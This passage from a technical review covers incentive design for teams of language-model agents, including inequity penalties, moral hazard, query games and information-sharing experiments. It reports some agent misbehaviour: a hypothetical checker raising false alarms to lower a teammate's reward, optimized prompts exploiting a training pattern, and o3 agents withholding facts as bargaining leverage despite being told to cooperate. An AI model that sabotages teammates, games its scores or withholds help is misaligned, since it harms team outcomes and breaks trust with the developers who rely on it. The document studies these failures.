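All three are the agent's own running totals, and the lowest and highest are those it has had so far. In the prisoners' game, the same rescaling gives each prisoner 0.67 when both stay loyal to each other. With the rescaled comparison, both types of agent in Harvest cooperated, and the targeted attacks ended. The new version also weighted the penalties differently for different agents and had agents estimate the others' rewards from what they could see, so rescaling may not be the only cause of these changes.

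The same trouble could arise between a planner and a checker. Suppose the planner earns up to 1 for a plan that works, while the checker earns 0.1 per error it catches and rarely finds more than three. When both do their jobs perfectly, the planner earns 1 and the checker earns 0.3. With Gemma's envy of 0.45, the checker's utility is 0.3 − 0.45 × 0.7, or about −0.02. If the checker raises a false alarm that lowers the planner's reward by 0.4, the gap between their rewards shrinks to 0.3 and the checker's utility rises to about 0.17.

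GRPO would amplify this incentive. If the gap were the same in every run, subtracting the group's average would cancel the penalty. But if the checker raises a false alarm in one run out of four, that run gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it were the only success in the group.

Rescaling removes the incentive. Both agents score 1 when they do their best, so there is no gap between them. The false alarm puts the checker 0.4 ahead, and with a guilt of 0.54 its utility falls from 0.3 to about 0.08. However, each role's range is hard to find. A planner that writes one plan per task has no history within the task, so a developer would have to estimate its range from other tasks, some of them much harder. A lazy checker that has never caught more than one error would appear to be doing its best whenever it catches one.

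### The preferences models already have

A language model already has habits from earlier training when a developer adds a penalty. Researchers have measured these habits mostly with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The lowest offer a player accepts gives an estimate of its envy, α, and generous offers suggest guilt. If a player is just willing to take 2 out of 10, then 2 − 6α = 0 and α is 0.33.

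Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, found that most of the models they fitted had more guilt than people and less envy. One exception, LLaMa 2 13B, rejected every offer. Later estimates for two models point the same way:

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| People, as cited by Corazzini and colleagues | 0.6–1.0 | 0.2–0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| People, in the study used as the benchmark for GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.24 |

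Corazzini and colleagues describe Gemma's pattern, with guilt above envy, as the reverse of the human one. The human order is less settled than that, since guilt also exceeded envy among the 112 people in the table's last row. Gemma's fitted envy parameter, an α of 0.45, is also odd because the model accepted almost any positive offer. A player with that α should refuse 1 out of 10, because its utility would be 1 − 0.45 × 8 = −2.6. Accepting that offer implies an α of at most 0.125.

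The figures for GPT-4o come from *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, which also used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time after its partner cooperated, compared with 31% for people, and changing the payoffs hardly affected its behavior. Either a fixed habit of cooperating or an aversion to being ahead would produce a high β. The smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same game, so strong guilt isn't a general trait of language models.

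Envy matters in Harvest because it leads to punishment, and several language models punish unfairness. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an observer watched one player divide 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could give up some of them, as many as 9 depending on the round, to cut the divider's earnings to zero. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished more often than people did. People punished more often when the split was more unequal and less often when punishing required more points. The models rarely punished an even split, often punished a 16 to 14 split, and changed little as the split became more unequal. The number of points required also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing required more points.

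Envy in Fehr and Schmidt's sense can't explain that jump. Under their formula, moving from 15:15 to 16:14 raises the observer's gain from punishing by only half of α. The models behaved more as if they were enforcing a rule that splits must be equal. In a team, such agents could spend heavily on punishing trivial differences, much as fines drained the groups in Harvest. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar task in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*. Their agents, whose prompts included detailed human profiles, did respond to both the degree of unfairness and the price of punishing.

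More recent models seem to give less weight to gaps between players. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three social dilemmas. Each model played up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it was given. The study used each model's choices to estimate the weights it gave to money, the gap between the players and the environment, while allowing for short-sighted or erratic play. Without special instructions, all three models gave the gap almost no weight. The method uses a single weight for gaps in either direction, so the estimates aren't directly comparable with the table above.

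### Do these preferences hold across prompts?

Inequity aversion is mostly not useful in teams of language models unless the prompt states that preference. Ross and colleagues found that most models behaved inconsistently from one setting to the next. Liu and colleagues got models to punish more by asking them to rate their emotions before deciding.

The clearest evidence comes from social value orientation, a standard measure of how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff. The person makes six choices between ways of dividing points, and the average amounts become an angle:

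$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\frac{\bar c_{\text{other}} - 50}{\bar c_{\text{self}} - 50}$$

Social value orientation can be measured as an angle, based on how someone divides points between themselves and another person. Someone who averages 100 points for themselves and 50 for the other person has an angle of 0°, and someone who averages 85 for each has 45°. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave this test to eight models. Listing the same options in reverse order lowered the angle on average. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own.

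Even a consistent answer on such a test may not predict what an agent does in a game. In Abels and colleagues' choice tests, all three models valued the other player's payoff about as much as their own, but they gave it almost no weight in the dilemmas. A developer who picks a model for its fairness should therefore observe how it behaves in a game, preferably one close to the real task.

### Installing a preference

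*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* first tried describing a selfish or a moral character in GPT-4o's prompt. The model kept cooperating at high rates, and the payoffs still had little effect on its choices. Fine-tuning on the best moves under each character's utility function worked better. The training data for each character covered 400 sets of payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and included the calculation as well as the answer.

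The rate at which the selfish version repaid cooperation fell from 98% to zero. The moral version, which gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what would happen if everyone acted as it did, repaid cooperation 89% of the time, but only 32% when the payoffs made cooperation least worthwhile. However, the selfish version always cooperated when it moved first, even where its stated expectations made this a mistake. Both versions also retained some guilt, with fitted values of 0.22 and 0.44 against a target of zero.

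The same method could instil inequity aversion. Suppose both players get 65 if they cooperate, while a lone defector gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. If the first player cooperates, a selfish second player defects, since 90 is more than 65. With a β of 0.54, defecting is worth only 90 − 0.54 × 80 = 46.8, so the correct answer in the training data would be to cooperate. The researchers instead favoured examples that inequity aversion couldn't explain, to keep the types distinct.

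Prompting has become more effective since GPT-4o. When Abels and colleagues told their three models to care only about equality, the estimated weight averaged 0.98 out of 1, and the preference carried over well from one game to another. The models followed weaker instructions less precisely. When the intended weight was −0.5, a moderate preference for inequality, the estimate was −0.27. The study tested only one wording of each instruction, so it is unknown how much a paraphrase would change the result.

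Saponara and colleagues put a person's six test answers and the resulting angle into the prompt and told the model to act accordingly. The models then played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take 75% of a growing pot. Models given higher angles generally passed more. Across the human profiles, the prompts brought the models' play closer to that of real participants, cutting the average error by 25% in one version of the game and 36% in the other. In the first version, though, six of the eight models still matched people less closely than an agent that chose at random.

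Social value orientation differs from inequity aversion. An agent that weighs both payoffs equally values giving 10 points to a partner who is far ahead as much as giving them to one who is behind. This preference may be more useful than inequity aversion when the goal is a high team total, but it leaves the agent open to exploitation, as a summed reward does.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments trained a team of language models with an inequity penalty. A useful test would use a task that gives the agents different individual rewards. It would train the same team on those rewards alone, on a team reward, and on individual rewards with a guilt penalty, with an envy penalty, and with both. Each version would need the same computing budget and several training runs.

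The test should mainly measure the team's total result, since agents can also reach equality by holding each other back. If the roles differ, the test should compare raw rewards with rewards rescaled to each role. It should also apply the penalty after each turn in one condition and only at the end in another, because the delayed penalty failed in Cleanup and Harvest.

Envy should be tested separately, both with and without a way for agents to punish teammates, such as docking their budgets. The chore example suggests that without a way to punish, envy would only discourage agents from helping first.

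The last requirement is to train a new agent against the finished team, only for its own reward, to see whether guilt has made the others easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as quite exploitable, and a language model might exploit them by talking as well as by acting. Players trained with Advantage Alignment have already passed a test of this kind.

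## Do payoffs stated in a prompt change what language model agents do?

Telling a model to value equality gives it a new goal. A developer can instead state the payoffs of each action and let the agent choose. This matters most for tasks such as checking a teammate's plan, where one agent does the work and another benefits.

### Moral hazard in teams

Moral hazard arises when someone bears the burden of an effort that others can't observe. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed it in groups that produce something together. An effort can be worthwhile for the team but not for the member who makes it, because that member bears the whole burden and gets only part of the benefit.

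Suppose two agents split their team's output equally, and each can make an effort that lowers its own payoff by 4 and adds 6 to the output. If both work, they produce 12, and each ends up with 6 − 4 = 2. If one stops while the other continues, the one that stops gets half of 6, or 3. The one still working gets 3 − 4 = −1, and would get 0 if it stopped too. So both stop, and the team produces nothing.

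No other way of dividing the output solves this. Nobody can see who stopped, so pay can depend only on the total. To keep both agents working, each must lose at least 4 when output falls from 12 to 6, so their combined pay must fall by at least 8. But output falls by only 6. Border (2004) proves in *Moral hazard in teams* that a rule that always pays out exactly what the team produced can't make the most efficient level of effort stable. The proof covers any number of agents who can vary their effort continuously.

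A rule that sometimes withholds money can give each agent a reason to work. If each agent gets 5 when output reaches 12 and nothing otherwise, each gains 1 by working and loses that gain by stopping. Someone outside the team has to keep whatever the agents aren't paid, and Holmstrom saw this as an advantage of firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers.

The problem is easier to solve in reinforcement learning, because a reward is only a number and the developer doesn't have to divide it. With a team reward, each agent receives the full 12, which removes the dilemma as it did for the shared chore. Moral hazard returns when agents share a limited resource, such as a computing budget, or when a prompt credits each agent with only part of the team's success.

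### Paying to find a teammate's danger

Malenfant built a text game around this problem. Two agents each have a case with four options. Each agent can see the value of every option in its case, but one option is unsafe, and only its partner can find out which. In one example, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the option worth 13 is unsafe. The correct choice is the one worth 8, but the agent can't know this without a warning.

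1. Each agent chooses between local work and a query. Local work means answering an easy question about its own case, such as which option has the lowest value, and earns 0.35. A query earns nothing, costs 0.10 and reveals the unsafe option in the partner's case.
2. An agent that made a query can post an anonymous warning.
3. Both agents make their final choices. A correct choice earns the agent 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both are correct.

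If agents pass on what they learn, follow the warnings they receive and choose wrongly without one, the payoffs are:

| First agent's payoff | Partner queries | Partner works locally |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent queries** | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| **First agent works locally** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Querying has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is at least 90% likely to query too, so an agent that chooses local work may be selfish or may doubt that its partner will query.

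To remove the doubt, Malenfant ran a second version with a scripted partner that always queries. The agent's own query then guarantees success for the team, and local work guarantees failure. Success is worth 1 in total, and the agent gets a share of it, α, which the prompt states. With a query cost of k, the agent's payoffs are

$$U_{\text{query}} = 0.15 + \alpha - k, \qquad U_{\text{local}} = 0.15 + 0.35$$

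Querying earns the agent more than local work when its share α is greater than 0.35 + k. With a query cost k of 0.10, the agent should switch to querying at a share of 0.45. At a share of 0.40, it should work locally, because a query earns it 0.45 and local work earns 0.50. At a share of 0.50, it should query, because a query then earns it 0.55. In both cases, the two agents together gain from the query, since success brings them 1 and the query costs 0.10 plus the forgone 0.35.

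### How closely models follow the numbers

Malenfant had each model make 45 decisions at each of 67 combinations of share and cost. GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 switched close to the predicted share, with mean errors of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030. For example, when the prediction was 0.45, Sol switched at 0.438, Nemotron at 0.474 and Opus at 0.421. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 queried more than half the time in every combination, so they had no switching point.

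| Decisions to query (%) | Query pays 0.05 less | Both pay the same | Query pays 0.05 more | All cases where a query pays less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 46.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 |
| Fable 5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 |

The errors for Sol and Nemotron come almost entirely from ties. Malenfant estimated each switching point by interpolating between shares 0.05 apart, so even a model that always takes the higher payoff gets an error that depends on its choice when payoffs are equal. The task was also easy, because the prompt showed the payoff for each action and the model only had to pick the larger one.

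Opus's small error is misleading, because Opus queried more often when querying reduced its payoff more. It queried in 14.8% of cases when the loss was 0.05 and in about 59% when the loss was larger. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would never query at a loss, and one that weighed its payoff against its partner's safety should query less as the loss grew.

When Fable queried at a loss, it usually wrote that local work paid more, but that it was rejecting the gain because the partner would make an unsafe choice. It sometimes called the private gain synthetic. The prompt asked for a brief payoff check and a safety or format check, which may have encouraged this kind of answer. A model's stated reason also isn't necessarily what caused its choice.

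Understanding a payoff, acting on it and being willing to cooperate are therefore separate. All five models understood the payoffs. Sol and Nemotron also acted on them, so they never helped when doing so would lower their own payoff, whereas Fable did. A developer can steer Sol and Nemotron with stated payoffs, but badly chosen payoffs will steer them away from useful work just as reliably.

### The same game without a script

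In the full game, both agents are copies of the model and make all the decisions themselves. Each gets 0.65 − k if both query, where k is the amount deducted for querying, and 0.35 if both work locally, so both are better off querying when k is below 0.30. But an agent whose partner queries can get 0.50 by working locally, so when k is above 0.15, each does better by leaving the querying to the other.

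| Agents that query (%), by query cost | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 77.8 | 70.0 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 53.3 | 45.6 | 13.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.7 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 48.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 20.0 | 24.4 |
| Fable 5 | 55.6 | 26.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

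Fable, the most cooperative model with a scripted partner, was the first to give up querying in the full game. Malenfant describes this switch as early compared with the cost of 0.30, where querying stops being better for the pair, but it is close to 0.15, where a selfish agent would stop even if it were sure of its partner. Fable's team never succeeded at any cost, partly because about half its agents broke the required output format at some stage. Fable may have been more cooperative with the scripted partner because the script made the harm to that partner certain, whereas a query in the full game might achieve nothing.

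Sol changed in the opposite direction. At a cost of 0.20 and an equal share, a query yields a payoff 0.05 lower than local work even when the partner is certain to query. At those payoffs, Sol never queried with a scripted partner but queried 77.8% of the time in the full game. This is probably because the scripted version could display one total for each action, while the totals in the full game depend on what the partner does.

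Larger teams make cooperation harder because the 0.50 reward for success requires everyone to choose correctly. With ten agents and a query cost of 0.10, an agent gains by querying only if each of the other nine is at least about 98.8% likely to query. Opus's query rate fell from 90.0% with two agents to 14.7% with ten, and its teams of six or more never succeeded. Sol still queried 96.0% of the time, but the few missed queries cut its team success rate to 68.9%.

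### Rewriting prompts to raise the team's score

As described earlier, Muse succeeded with prompts that GEPA had rewritten to improve the team's score. GEPA received only the score and a record of play with the hidden answers removed. Even so, all three rewritten prompts used the pattern in the practice games, telling Muse to avoid the highest option and take the second highest.

This was the better strategy by the game's own score. Each agent earns 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1 when both guess correctly without querying, but only 0.55 when both query and succeed. Using a reliable pattern to avoid unnecessary work isn't a fault in itself, but the agents kept applying the rule after the pattern had gone. When Malenfant made the lowest option the unsafe one, Muse's agents with these prompts avoided it but always passed over the best option, which was now safe. Muse with its original prompt succeeded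 in all of those games.

Team success in the original games also didn't show which prompts would keep working when the games changed. Opus succeeded in every original game with each of its three rewritten prompts. With the prompt that required a query every time, it still succeeded in every game after the pattern changed. With the other two, which relied on the pattern, its success rate fell to 12.5% when the position of the danger varied and to zero when the lowest option became unsafe. Nemotron's three prompts split in the same way.

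### Rewarding a query for what it changes

Malenfant's solution is CREDIT, short for "Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer". It still uses GEPA to propose new instructions, but changes the practice games and how it scores them.

For each pair of cases, CREDIT creates four versions that look identical to the agents. In each case, the unsafe option is either the highest or the second highest, which gives two possibilities per case and four for the pair. A rule that uses only the visible values can't be right in all four. CREDIT then replays each game with a query and with local work, much as C3 does with messages when training a model's weights. An agent that queries in all four versions gets a credit of

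$$C = \max\Big(0,\; \min_h \big[R_{\text{query}}(h) - R_{\text{local}}(h)\big]\Big)$$

Here h is one of the four versions, and R is the team's average score. The second term uses the best available local action. Because the formula takes the minimum, a query earns credit only if it improves the score in every version.

CREDIT first rewrites the instruction for choosing between a query and local work, then the one for writing warnings, then the one for using them, and finally all three together. This prevents a badly written warning from making a useful query look worthless.

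The table compares team success when the unsafe option is always the highest, when it varies, and when it is always the lowest. Each figure is an average over three rewritten prompts.

| Team success (%), GEPA → CREDIT | Highest unsafe | Varies | Lowest unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 12.5 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 41.7 → 100.0 | 33.3 → 100.0 |
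| Qwen3-4B | 15.6 → 29.2 | 15.4 → 52.6 | 16.9 → 66.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 2.9 → 42.2 | 29.9 → 54.2 | 48.4 → 52.1 |
| Gemma 4B | 15.1 → 26.0 | 20.6 → 40.6 | 24.5 → 47.9 |

The smaller models still had trouble using warnings. OLMo-7B queried 99% of the time and reported the danger accurately in about 99% of cases, yet its team succeeded only about half the time.

The credit formula itself contributed little to the results for Muse and Opus. When both agents query and succeed, the score is 0.55. If the software replaces one query with local work, the score falls to 0.20 when the uninformed partner guesses wrong but rises to 0.775 when it guesses right. An uninformed partner that sticks to either of the top two options is right in some of the four versions. The smallest gain is then 0.55 − 0.775 = −0.225, so the credit is zero. In the final stage, Opus's credit was zero for every case that Malenfant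 used to select prompts, and Muse's was positive in only 11 of 96.

For both models, only the first stage changed the prompt. That stage compares the worst results of querying and local work, and querying's is better. The improvement therefore seems to come from the matched versions and this simpler comparison.

CREDIT also led Muse and Opus to query every time, even when querying made no difference. When the lowest option was always unsafe, the visibly best option was already safe, and none of Opus's queries improved the result. Its agents still lost points for querying and scored 0.55, although agents that skipped the queries could have scored up to 1. With its original prompt, Opus had succeeded in all of those games and almost never queried. A developer could probably have got the same behaviour by writing "always query" in the prompt.

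### Role descriptions against payoffs

Most prompts for agent teams describe a role, and the role may suggest a different choice than the payoffs do. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested this with language model agents playing an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each agent made one choice, such as whether to pollute or invest in clean production, without seeing the others' choices.

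In 41 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs made it stable for everyone to choose the green option, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own choice. In the other 12, the stable outcome was for everyone to choose the selfish option. Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran each scenario five times with and without role descriptions, and with the payoffs either in a table or only implied by the story. The results table shows how often all four choices together formed a stable outcome.

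| Stable outcomes (%) | Role, payoffs hidden | Role, payoffs shown | No role, payoffs hidden | No role, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish scenarios** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Green scenarios** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
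| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |

In the selfish scenarios, the Qwen models did not often reach the stable outcome unless they had no role and could see the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that roles override incentives. But agents without a role were also told that they were players in a strategic game and should choose an action based on the payoffs, and this extra instruction may explain part of the difference.

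The measure also misses smaller effects, because a single agent can prevent a stable outcome. With roles and hidden payoffs, all four agents chose the green option in 45% of Llama's runs of the selfish scenarios and 58% of Mistral's, but in none when the payoffs were visible. Showing the payoffs therefore changed some agents' choices, though never all four at once.

The results in the green scenarios are harder to explain simply as roles competing with payoffs. Without roles, showing Qwen2.5-32B the payoffs cut its rate of stable outcomes from 96.1% to 16.6%, even though the payoffs favoured the green outcome. The model may have struggled with a table of 16 possible outcomes, or the words "strategic game" may have suggested selfish play.

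These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and Malenfant's results suggest that current models handle payoffs much better. The effect of personas on behaviour in social dilemmas is also uncertain, according to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026).

### From numbered games to ordinary work

A payoff stated in a prompt works as an instruction about priorities, which the model weighs against other instructions. It isn't a reward in the training sense, because a model with fixed weights receives nothing when the prompt promises it 0.35 or a bonus for sharing information. This makes it easier to understand why Fable put a teammate's safety ahead of a gain that existed only in the prompt.

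Ordinary work also rarely provides such numbers. An agent deciding whether to check a teammate's code doesn't know whether the code contains an error, whether the teammate would act on a warning, or how much a delay would matter. Sol and Fable behaved very differently once their payoffs depended on a partner's choices, so the accurate switching points from the scripted game are a poor guide to such decisions.

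The way a game is presented can affect how agents play, even when the game itself stays the same. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested older models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in several languages. Models that did better in English tended to do worse in Vietnamese.

The games are more relevant where a team has real prices, such as a fee for each search or a fixed token budget. Stating such a price to save money may also discourage agents from checking each other's work. A plain instruction about which checks are worth the expense may be safer, because the agent doesn't have to work out the trade-off from incomplete numbers. To compare the two prompts, a developer could plant errors in one agent's work and count how often its teammates look for, report and correct them under each prompt.

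## Do language model agents help each other when helping is free?

In Malenfant's game, an agent had to give up some of its own payoff to warn its partner. But much of the help in a real team takes little effort. An agent can forward a file with a few tokens and may save another agent hours of work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether language models give this kind of help when a prompt asks them to cooperate. Some did so reliably, but others often ignored requests.

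### A game in which sharing costs nothing

Ten copies of a model play employees of a company for 20 rounds. The game contains 100 facts, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with different ones. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular facts, and a public directory shows which agent holds each fact. On its turn, an agent can request facts, send facts and submit finished tasks any number of times. An agent keeps its copy of any fact it sends.

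Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Agent i's payoff and the team's total are

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\, x_{i,t}, \qquad W = \sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

where r is the $10,000 and x is the number of tasks that agent i submits in round t. Suppose agent 3 sends agent 1 the last fact it needs. The team's total rises by $10,000, but all of it goes to agent 1, and agent 3's payoff stays the same. An agent that cares only about its own payoff therefore has no direct reason either to send the fact or to withhold it. But the prompt tells all the agents to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate, and an agent that follows this instruction should always send the fact. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the instruction-utility gap.

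A selfish agent is exactly indifferent to sharing facts only in a single exchange. Over 20 rounds, it might share them to earn goodwill or hold them back to trade. The prompt also shows individual payoffs only as figures on a revenue board, and never tells agents to maximise their own.

Yadav and colleagues measured output against a simple program that requests every missing fact, answers every request and submits immediately. Each agent running the program needs two rounds to finish two tasks, so ten agents should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. They finished 204, which the paper treats as the maximum. But a team could finish about 380 if every agent sent all its facts to everyone in the first round and then submitted two tasks in each of the other 19 rounds.

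### Unwilling or unable?

A team can underperform because its agents don't share facts or because they fail to ask for the right ones or submit on time. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests or the replies. When requests are automated, software asks the listed holders for every missing fact, so the agents only have to reply and submit. When replies are automated, software truthfully answers every request, so the agents only have to ask and submit.

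| Output (% of the ceiling) | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

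The contrast is clearest for o3, whose agents could ask and submit almost perfectly when software supplied the replies but produced very little when they depended on each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. Its agents shared well but often failed to get what they needed.

o3 answered about 60% of requests, which sounds much better than an output of 17%. But if an agent needs four facts from others and each request has a 60% chance of a reply, all four arrive at the first attempt only 13% of the time. Occasional withholding can therefore stop most of a team's work.

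Some of what looks like unwillingness when requests are automated, however, is probably difficulty handling the extra messages, since automated requests go out every round. o3-mini's output fell from 50.4% to 17.2% with automation, although having software ask on its behalf should not make an agent less willing to share. Its reply rate fell from 95% to 77%, and it submitted only 61% of the tasks it had all the facts for, down from 95%. GPT-5-mini's output halved even though it answered a larger share of requests.

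The paper also reports that capability doesn't predict cooperation, based on a correlation of only 0.16 between output and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. With eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.8, so there could still be a strong relationship in either direction. A stronger model can make a worse team, though, as o3 did compared with o3-mini.

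### Bargaining over free information

The prompt required each agent to explain its strategy in a field called "private thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding facts, using them as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a fact "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market. Bargaining is especially harmful among copies of one model, because no facts are sent if every agent waits for another to send first.

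Yadav and colleagues conclude that the unwilling models withheld facts deliberately. The notes support this for o3, although a model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones, and a keyword search can count innocent uses of a word like "leverage". But only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained such phrases, even though it finished an average of just 27 tasks in those runs.

Some agents may have withheld information because they mistakenly thought they would lose it by sending it. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". The prompt describes sending as a "transfer", which may have encouraged this mistake.

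### A procedure, a bonus and hidden earnings

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Procedure:** the prompt tells agents to request everything they need, send what others request and submit as soon as they can.
- **Bonus:** an agent earns $1,000, or 10% of a task's value, for each fact it truthfully shares.
- **Hidden earnings:** the prompt leaves out the other agents' revenues, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes.

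| Tasks finished (change) | No remedy | Procedure | Bonus | Hidden earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 (+82.6%) | 100.0 (+190.7%) | 42.0 (+22.1%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 (+99.3%) | 137.3 (+74.5%) | 117.1 (+48.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 (+5.9%) | 125.8 (−4.7%) | 112.2 (−15.0%) |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but only to half the ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4 already shared well, and its changes are small enough to be due to chance.

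The paper recommends bonuses for unwilling models and procedures for incompetent ones, but GPT-5-mini, which looked unwilling in the automation test, gained more from the procedure than from the bonus. This isn't surprising, since one of the procedure's three rules is to send what other agents request. The procedure raised output for all eight models and is easy to add, so a developer should probably try it first.

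Hiding earnings helped GPT-5-mini, and Yadav and colleagues attribute the improvement to less rivalry. But hiding earnings also involved deleting the agents' notes. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall reduces cooperation in repeated social dilemmas, so the improvement could also have come from the agents forgetting old grievances.

### The bonus as individual credit

The sharing bonus is a simple, hand-designed form of individual credit. It pays for an action that usually helps, without measuring whether it helped this time. Suppose a task needs four facts, each held by a different teammate. The task fails if any fact is missing, so each sender's difference reward is the full $10,000. The Shapley value divides the $10,000 equally among the four senders and the agent that submits the task, giving each $2,000. The bonus gives each sender $1,000. If the recipient never uses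 a fact, the agent that sent it gets nothing under the difference reward or the Shapley value but still gets the bonus.

This inaccuracy matters little when sharing is free. A selfish agent is then indifferent to sharing, so in theory even a $1 bonus would make it share. If helping has a cost, the bonus must exceed it, so a developer has to set the bonus more carefully.

The bonus also gives agents a reason to send facts that nobody requested. Gemini 2.5 Pro's truthful messages rose from 108% to 126% of the requests it received. This didn't turn into spamming because the game ignores duplicates, so sending a teammate the same fact twice earns no extra bonus. The software also stores the true value of every fact. Unrequested facts could be useful, since new tasks draw on the same 100 facts.

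Ordinary work has few of these protections. An agent could paraphrase an old finding or split one report into ten messages, and its teammates would use tokens and context reading the extra messages. The risk is greater if the bonus becomes a training reward. Yadav and colleagues' models had fixed weights, so they could not learn such tricks over many games. Moonshot had to guard against a similar problem with its bonus for creating subagents.

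When agents have different owners, there may be nobody to pay a bonus. *CoopEval* found that two other mechanisms, contracts and mediators, worked best among capable models in social dilemmas. Under a contract, players agree to pay each other depending on the outcome. A mediator makes decisions for players who choose to let it.

### Newer models often fail to notice

The eight models Yadav and colleagues tested all date from 2025. The closest test of current models is *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks 18 models. It scores each model only on tasks the model can solve alone when given all the facts, so failures aren't due to a lack of basic ability.

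In the information-sharing tasks, a teammate knows the deciding fact but doesn't realise it matters, and the model has to get the teammate to share it. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed between 91% and 94% of these tests, compared with 20% for GPT-6 Luna and 13% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the initiative tasks, the team needs something done that is nobody's job. The three leading models passed between 72% and 87% of these, while Claude Haiku 5.5 passed only 5%.

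Models mostly failed the initiative tasks because they didn't notice the need. In a closer study of six models, the model had not noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. In one task, a supplier announces a price rise while a colleague on leave has a large order waiting. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue and placed the order early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. Three leading models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days and 72% on busy ones.

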